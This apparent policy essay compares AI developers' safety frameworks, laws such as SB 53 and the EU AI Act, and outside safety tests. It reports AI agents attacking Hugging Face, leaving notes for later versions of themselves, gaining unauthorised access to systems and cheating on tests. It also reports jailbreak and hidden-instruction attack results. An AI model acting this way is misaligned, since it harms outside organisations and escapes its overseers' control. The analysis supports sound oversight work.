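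Some of these failures matter more than others. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, so it was unlikely to build a frontier model. Zhipu is a more serious case. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that Zhipu claimed in August that its GLM-5.3 model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test. Even if that claim is exaggerated, Zhipu needs a policy more than several companies in the table do. It also releases its models' weights, so it cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

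DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two other leading Chinese developers, never signed the Seoul pledge but did sign a Chinese one. In December 2024, 17 companies promised to test models for safety before releasing them, and five others signed an updated version in July 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Since August 2023, Chinese law has also required a security assessment for public AI services that can influence opinion. These rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, not catastrophes. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without publishing the results, so a company with no public policy may still do some safety testing.

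The newest American laboratories also fall outside the pledge. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a few weeks after leaving OpenAI and after the Seoul summit. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Each company raised at least $2 billion within a year of launching, and Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open models. None of the three appeared on METR's December list. A law can cover a new laboratory from the day it meets the legal test, whereas a pledge covers it only if it is asked to join and signs.

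### When the laws start to apply

California's SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He asked a group of experts for advice, which they gave in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and its amended version largely follows California's thresholds. Illinois lawmakers addressed the same subject in SB 315.

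The European Union relies on its AI Act and a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show another way that they meet the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Rule | What triggers the duty to have a full safety policy | When it applies |
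|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | From 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Offering a model with "systemic risk" in the EU, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | New models from 2 August 2025; enforcement a year later |

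A company's revenue shows roughly whether it can afford compliance. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, has criticised Amodei's proposals for federal rules, arguing that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs and small ones cannot. A revenue test answers that objection, but it measures sales, and a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it.

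Training compute tracks capability more closely, and a company knows it before release. But even companies with hardly any sales can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40% of that in training. At this rate, the run would take about 70 million chip-hours, or five months on 20,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, which any of the three new American laboratories could pay.

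A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If their efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about 10²⁵ two years later and would fall below California's threshold. SB 53 allows for this by having a state department recommend updates to the law's definitions each year.

The EU requires developers to have a safety framework before they offer a model in its market, whatever their revenue. This protects European customers in good time, but a model can cause harm before it goes on sale, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

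Ashdown Labs is a hypothetical company with 60 employees and $3 billion from investors. In January 2027 it starts a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its researchers start using the model in May, and the company starts selling access in the United States in September and enters the EU market in March 2028. Its revenue is $20 million in 2027, $200 million in 2028 and $700 million in 2029.

| Date | What the law requires of Ashdown |
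|---|---|
| January 2027 | Protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents in California |
| September 2027 | Publish a basic report on the model in California |
| March 2028 | Have a full safety framework for the EU |
| January 2030 | Publish and follow a full safety framework in California |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the first two duties depend on compute alone. If Ashdown stays out of Europe, it can sell a very powerful model for 28 months before any of these laws requires a full safety policy. If a small Google subsidiary had built the same model, California would have required the policy immediately because its revenue test includes affiliates, even though the model would be equally dangerous.

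Companies tend to wait for a legal deadline, as they did for the Seoul deadline. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic published the plan 81 days after Newsom signed the law and 13 days before the law took effect, even though the company had had a safety policy for over two years.

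For companies that already had policies, the law can turn a broken promise into a legal violation. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and review it at least once a year, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties if it does not, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. A weakness of both systems is that companies write their own frameworks and can lower their legal risk by promising less.

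### What Delaware law expects of directors

Directors of a Delaware corporation have a duty to monitor the company from its first day, regardless of its revenue or how much compute it uses. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's business.

The modern form of the duty owes much to *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's products killed three people. The company recalled everything it sold, laid off over a third of its workforce and nearly ran out of money. A shareholder sued the directors, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", but the shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for it, did not discuss it regularly and did not require managers to report problems. The court held that directors must make a good-faith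 effort to set up a system for the board itself to monitor such a risk. Blue Bell's managers had followed some safety rules, but that did not show that the directors were overseeing safety.

A lower Delaware court applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly before the first crash. Boeing created a safety committee in August 2019, five months after the second crash. The court allowed the main claim to proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

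Like Blue Bell, a frontier developer earns nearly all its income from one kind of product. Its directors would be unwise to leave model safety entirely to managers, even at a company of 60 people. But directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, for instance by making no effort to oversee safety or by knowingly ignoring warnings, so a weak committee that meets regularly may be enough to protect them.

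Delaware courts have also tied the duty mostly to breaches of law. In 2022, a judge dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a major cyberattack, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company had broken any cybersecurity law. SB 53 may therefore strengthen the duty for AI companies. Before 2026, a director could describe a weak safety policy as a business risk. Now a large developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, and shareholders could argue, though the argument is untested, that the board failed to watch for that.

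The duty does little to prevent external harm. Only shareholders can bring these cases, normally after the company has lost money, and any damages go to the company. People who got sick from the ice cream gained nothing from the suit against Blue Bell's directors. In the earlier model, directors have a reason to care about W, the company's own loss, but the duty gives them no extra reason to care about E. At a young company whose founders own most of the shares, nobody may be willing to sue.

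### The White House accord

Until 2026 the US government had asked AI companies for safety commitments but had set few deadlines. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and lists its layers of protection as internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee.

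The accord at first had no timetable. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced one, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly.
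- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent board committee should have met to review its compliance.

As of early December, none of these dates had arrived. The board committees would meet no more than a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so they may have little evidence to review. The White House says only that the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting. The accord may require little more than an extra agenda item from OpenAI, which has had a safety committee since 2024. It could change more at a signatory whose board has never dealt with model safety.

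Outsiders can check whether companies meet the accord's dates, as they could with the Seoul deadline. The Dumfries House Principles, another set of promises, give them much less to check. King Charles III presented the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies present. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles call on developers and deployers to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but their backers did not design them to shape future regulation. A company could endorse that call without adopting any specific measure.

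### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a US-backed standards body in July 2026 and compared it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

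The companies had first hoped to work with the government. White House officials drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) summarises this account from a report by The Information, which cited unnamed sources.

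Under the plan, the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, clarify what the companies' existing promises require, and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to Trump on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They had not publicly launched it by early December.

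The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. US law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules. The proposed AI body would have no government oversight and could not make anyone join. In those respects it is closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care than to INPO, which had a regulator's backing.

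Membership is the other difficulty. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though they might be included later if their models became capable enough. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg argues each company should be responsible for its own products. If only the three founders follow the rules, the companies most willing to slow down will be at a disadvantage, but if others have to follow them too, the three leaders will have written rules for their competitors. Some people in the industry already worry that the body could become a barrier to entry, particularly for open models.

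### Adopting from need or for legitimacy

Organisations often copy each other's rules, and two well-known studies suggest that early adopters have different reasons from later ones. In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) traced how 167 American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. These rules required cities to hire officials on merit instead of political loyalty. Cities adopted them quickly where the state required it and slowly elsewhere. Where the state did not require the rules, a city's characteristics, such as the make-up of its population, predicted adoption at first but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early cities adopted the rules to solve their own problems, while later ones did so because a proper city was by then expected to have them.

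That conclusion about later cities is indirect, because a motive the researchers did not measure could also explain the change. In *Customization or Conformity?* (1997), James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell looked more closely at what organisations adopted. They studied total quality management, a method for improving work processes, in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tailored the method to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the standard version, which improved their standing with outsiders but did less for efficiency.

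The AI table fits the first half of this pattern fairly well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the most capable models in 2023 and early 2024, so they had the greatest need for rules about dangerous capabilities. If capability had nothing to do with the order of adoption, the chance that the three most capable of the 12 companies would also be the first three to adopt is 1 in 220. But those companies also faced the most public scrutiny, so they had more to gain in legitimacy. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and OpenAI linked its first framework to earlier voluntary commitments. Need and legitimacy both gave these companies reasons to adopt early, so the dates don't show which mattered more.

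There is some evidence that later adopters conformed. Meta, Microsoft and G42 all published policies with every element on METR's list. Help with writing a policy is also easy to find. In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Siméon Campos says that his organisation SaferAI, which advises on risk management, co-wrote G42's framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) offers any developer free sample wording and blank sections to fill in. A company with little experience may write a better policy with a specialist's help, so borrowing is not necessarily a bad sign.

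Cohere and Nvidia joined late but wrote policies around risks in their own fields, such as insecure code and discrimination, and included only four and five of METR's elements, respectively. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the hospital study. The perfect score of the first three companies also doesn't prove that they were more serious. METR first drew up its list in August 2024 from the few policies that then existed, so the early policies helped define what counts as complete.

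Revisions may be a better sign that a company uses its policy, because people who apply a rule find faults in it. METR's list has revision dates for only four of the 12 companies: the three that adopted policies before Seoul, and xAI, which had to replace its draft. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 table adds a revised version from Meta. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026. This pattern supports the idea that early adopters treat their policies as working documents. It does not show that the policies became stricter, since one of Anthropic's revisions removed its promise to pause.

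Both studies imply that late adoption is more likely to be symbolic. The clearest candidate in the table is the xAI draft, which applied to no existing model. But early adoption may be symbolic too. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found commitments across the 12 policies so vague that outsiders could not easily tell whether companies had kept them. The median policy scored about 18%.

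The two studies also offer little insight into organisations that need a rule but never adopt it. Zhipu signed a pledge and built increasingly capable models, but still had no policy that METR recognised. Adoption no longer reveals much about the motives of companies that meet California's tests, just as it revealed little about the motives of cities whose states required civil service rules. A company's motives are easier to judge from what it does beyond the legal minimum, such as adopting a policy years before its revenue reaches $500 million.

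## Whether AI companies that formalised earlier behave more safely

It is fairly easy for outsiders to find out when an AI company published its first safety policy, but much harder to tell whether the policy made the company safer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the effectiveness of these policies as uncertain. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their policies, partly because most policies are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there is no standard outside audit.

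### What a fair test would need

A fair test would measure conduct in a way that doesn't depend on documents. If publishing a policy raises a company's safety score, early adopters will look good whatever they do. Better measures would include how hard it is to make a company's models help with an attack, how often its AI agents access systems they shouldn't, and whether the company holds back a model that does badly in tests.

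The test would also need more companies than there are. Only five developers have both a published safety policy and a score in the most recent index of AI companies' safety practices, so one unusual company can create a pattern or hide one.

Even with good data, researchers would have to separate the effect of timing from the effects of other differences between companies. Rich companies can afford both a policy and a large testing team. Companies with the most capable models face the dangers first, which gives them reason to adopt early, and they also attract the most scrutiny. Cautious founders may adopt a policy early, but they would probably have run a careful company without one.

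Statisticians usually handle this by estimating all the influences together. Here that would mean estimating five numbers from five companies: the effects of timing, wealth, capability and founders' values, plus a starting level. A simple model with five unknowns can fit almost any five scores perfectly, so a good fit would not be evidence that timing mattered.

### Three sets of scores

The broadest measure is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

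No company scored above a C+. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The institute relied mainly on public information and companies' survey answers, and could not verify the companies' claims.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study that gave a median score of 18%, covers only the text of 12 safety policies. The researchers scored each policy against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so even the leaders had left out measures that competitors had adopted. The researchers used the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained its promise to pause. They warned that a company would score badly if it was careful but its policy lacked detail,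 and would score well if it had a detailed policy but ignored it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring conduct. They split eight commitments from 2023, such as testing models and protecting their weights, into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

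This measure has gaps too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce them. Eleven scored zero for protecting model weights, though some may have had good security they preferred not to describe.

In the White House study, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. A two-month head start is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early reflected how the companies already worked and did little to change it.

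### A perfect correlation that proves little

The five companies with both a safety policy and an index score line up neatly.

| Company | First policy | Safety index, 2026 | Policy score | White House score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% (Google) |
| Meta | February 2025 | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |
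| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. Rank the *n* companies from earliest to latest adopter and from highest to lowest index score, and let *d* be the difference between a company's two ranks. Then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two orders match exactly, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one reverses the other. Every company has the same rank on both lists, so each *d* is zero and ρ is 1. If dates and scores were unrelated, a perfect match would occur by chance once in 120 times.

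A small change in the rankings would weaken this result. If two neighbouring companies swapped places in one ranking, ρ would fall to 0.9, and a match at least that close would occur by chance five times in 120.

The index also gives companies credit for written commitments. One of its six domains is devoted to grading published safety policies, and reviewers there gave slightly better grades to some companies that had no policy but had signed safety pledges. The institute took its indicators for that domain from SaferAI, so the index and the policy study partly measure the same thing. The White House scores have a similar problem. The three highest scorers were the only three of the 16 companies that had published a safety policy by the end of 2024, but Wang and colleagues counted such policies as evidence when scoring the companies.

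Looking only at the Current Harms domain reduces this problem. It covers how models do in safety tests, how companies respond to serious incidents, and some related practices. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D− and xAI an F. The correlation with adoption dates is still 0.97, so paperwork does not explain the whole pattern.

Adding the index's four companies without a policy to the ranking, tied as the last to adopt, lowers ρ to 0.87 for the overall score and to 0.66 for Current Harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no policy but got a C− for Current Harms, a better grade than Meta or xAI, which both have one.

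The study of 12 policies allows a slightly larger test. Most of the companies that met the Seoul deadline share a rank because they published at about the same time. Nvidia ranks last because METR still listed it without a policy in March 2025. With these ranks, the correlation between adoption date and policy score is about 0.4, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in five. Magic and Naver adopted policies months before the deadline but scored only 11% and 10%, while G42 and Meta adopted later and scored 24% and 21%. SaferAI had helped write G42's policy, which may have raised its score. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the correlation.

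### How the models do in outside tests

Outside tests of AI models don't rely on companies' safety documents. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or computer attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no general method of breaking the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. The safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were far cheaper to break, and costs across the four models differed by more than a factor of 100.

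Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, published another set of tests in December. One measured how often models cheat to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and two Anthropic models in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

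Google's models did best in a different test, in which attackers hid instructions in material the model was reading. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic's models were close behind.

Gray Swan's good results for OpenAI need some caution because Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. FAR.AI's results for OpenAI are also good.

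These tests partly support the idea that early adopters are safer, since the two earliest did well in all of them. But Google DeepMind adopted a policy nine months before xAI published even a draft, and its models were still about as easy to misuse as xAI's and cheated at least as often. Differences in what the policies required may explain this. Anthropic's policy tied protection against jailbreaks to a threshold, while Google DeepMind's 2024 policy did not tie particular safeguards to any threshold.

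### What companies did

The next table lists the order in which companies adopted formal safety governance alongside their serious incidents, alleged harms and weakened promises. It uses the companies' disclosures, the safety index and the policy study. Some of the harms date from before 2026.

| Company | Incidents and alleged harms | Promise it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents | Dropped its general promise to pause |
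| OpenAI | Agents attacked Hugging Face; families have sued over users' suicides | May relax safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without them |
| Google DeepMind | Families have sued Google over self-harm and deaths linked to chatbots | May weigh a model's added risk against that of competitors' models |
| Meta | Incidents involving sexual companion chatbots | Weakened its promise to pause |
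| xAI | Users reportedly made sexual images of children with Grok on a large scale | Replaced firm commitments on outside testing with optional ones |

Early adopters did not avoid serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that several prominent security breaches in 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face attack, including any notes its agents had left for later versions of themselves.

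The index's reviewers also criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its models and a military strike on a school in Iran that killed many civilians. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the system.

The harms differ in kind, so it is hard to rank the companies by them. A company could follow a policy on catastrophic risks perfectly and still sell a chatbot that harms a vulnerable teenager. The reports about Grok are strong evidence that xAI failed to protect people, but they are little help in judging whether its safety policy works.

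In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised to share in its draft policy. The model also exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. The final policy, published a month later, no longer contained those thresholds.

Google DeepMind's revisions were less abrupt but moved in a similar direction. Version 2.0 of its policy gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of its threshold for automated research, whereas version 3.0 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 2.0 also named three internal councils that could oversee safety decisions, but version 3.0 mentions only an unspecified governance function.

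The best-documented delays come from the two earliest adopters. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model and postponed a stage of training, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both had extremely capable models, so they had more reason to delay than companies with weaker ones.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in the month it happened, and Anthropic reported its own incidents nine days after that disclosure. Neither company could easily have kept these events secret, because some of the evidence was on other organisations' systems.

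### Why counts of disclosed incidents mislead

Ranking companies by disclosed incidents can put them in the wrong order, because a company can report only the incidents it detects. Suppose AI agents at a careful company break into outside systems ten times in a year, and the company detects and reports eight of the break-ins. At a careless company, agents break in 30 times, but the company detects and reports only three.

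For the same reason, a company's reported break-ins can rise even as its security improves. If the careless company then cut its break-ins from 30 to 20 and began detecting half of them, its reported total would rise from three to ten.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which was expanding its monitoring in the months when it notified more than 100 organisations about its agents. That number must partly reflect how widely the agents were operating, and may partly reflect how hard the company was looking. Outsiders cannot separate the two without knowing what share of past activity OpenAI has examined. To compare the total with a competitor's, they would also need to know how many hours each company's agents worked and what tools they could use.

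The same problem makes it hard to interpret a late adopter's lack of reported break-ins. Its agents may be well contained or too weak to escape, or nobody may have checked. US airlines avoid much of this difficulty because official investigators apply the same definitions to all of them, but AI has no equivalent. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two earliest adopters, have arranged outside reviews, so outsiders are most likely to find faults at those companies.

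### What might explain the pattern

If early adoption builds capacity, companies should get better at safety the longer they work under a policy. Anthropic's jailbreak protection is a good example, since the company built it to satisfy its own rule and it held up in an outside test. But time under a policy does not explain the difference between Meta and xAI. Both published their first document in February 2025 and had a D in the institute's winter 2025 index. By the following summer, Meta had risen to a D+ and xAI had fallen to an F.

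Part of xAI's fall may reflect poorer disclosure, because for the first time since the first edition, it did not answer the institute's survey. Reviewers also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. By contrast, they noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. A company's leadership may therefore matter more than when it adopted a safety policy.

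That fits the view that early adopters were already more cautious. Anthropic's founders would probably have spent heavily on safety even without a written policy. The White House study also supports this view. But caution explains OpenAI's record less well, since the company broke up its Superalignment team in 2024 and had gaps in its monitoring two years later. Government pressure and its lead in capability may better explain its early policy.

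Competition best explains what happened to promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned theirs, although their first policies appeared as much as 17 months apart. Several policies also tie a company's standards to those of its competitors, so when one company lowers its standards, others can lower theirs without breaking their own rules. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, and Google DeepMind compares its models with what is widely available. Even before Anthropic dropped its promise, its policy allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had none and Anthropic's own model would add little risk.

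Companies could try to solve this by agreeing on a slower pace, but competition law makes that risky. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, someone has sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Under the accord, signatories are to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may give them some legal protection.

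Competition has not weakened every safeguard, however. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain much harder to misuse than some others, and Google's resist hidden instructions well. Businesses want models that attackers cannot hijack, so a developer can recover some of the cost of these protections from its customers, but few customers will pay a developer to delay its next model by six months. If that is right, companies that formalised early may keep the safeguards that help them sell their models and lose the ones that mainly protect people other than their customers.

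California's law may eventually allow a better test, because its $500 million revenue threshold applies regardless of what a company's founders believe. Researchers could compare companies just above the threshold with similar ones just below it, using outside evaluations of their models from before and after the rule applied. They would need a few dozen frontier developers near the threshold, and there are currently hardly any.
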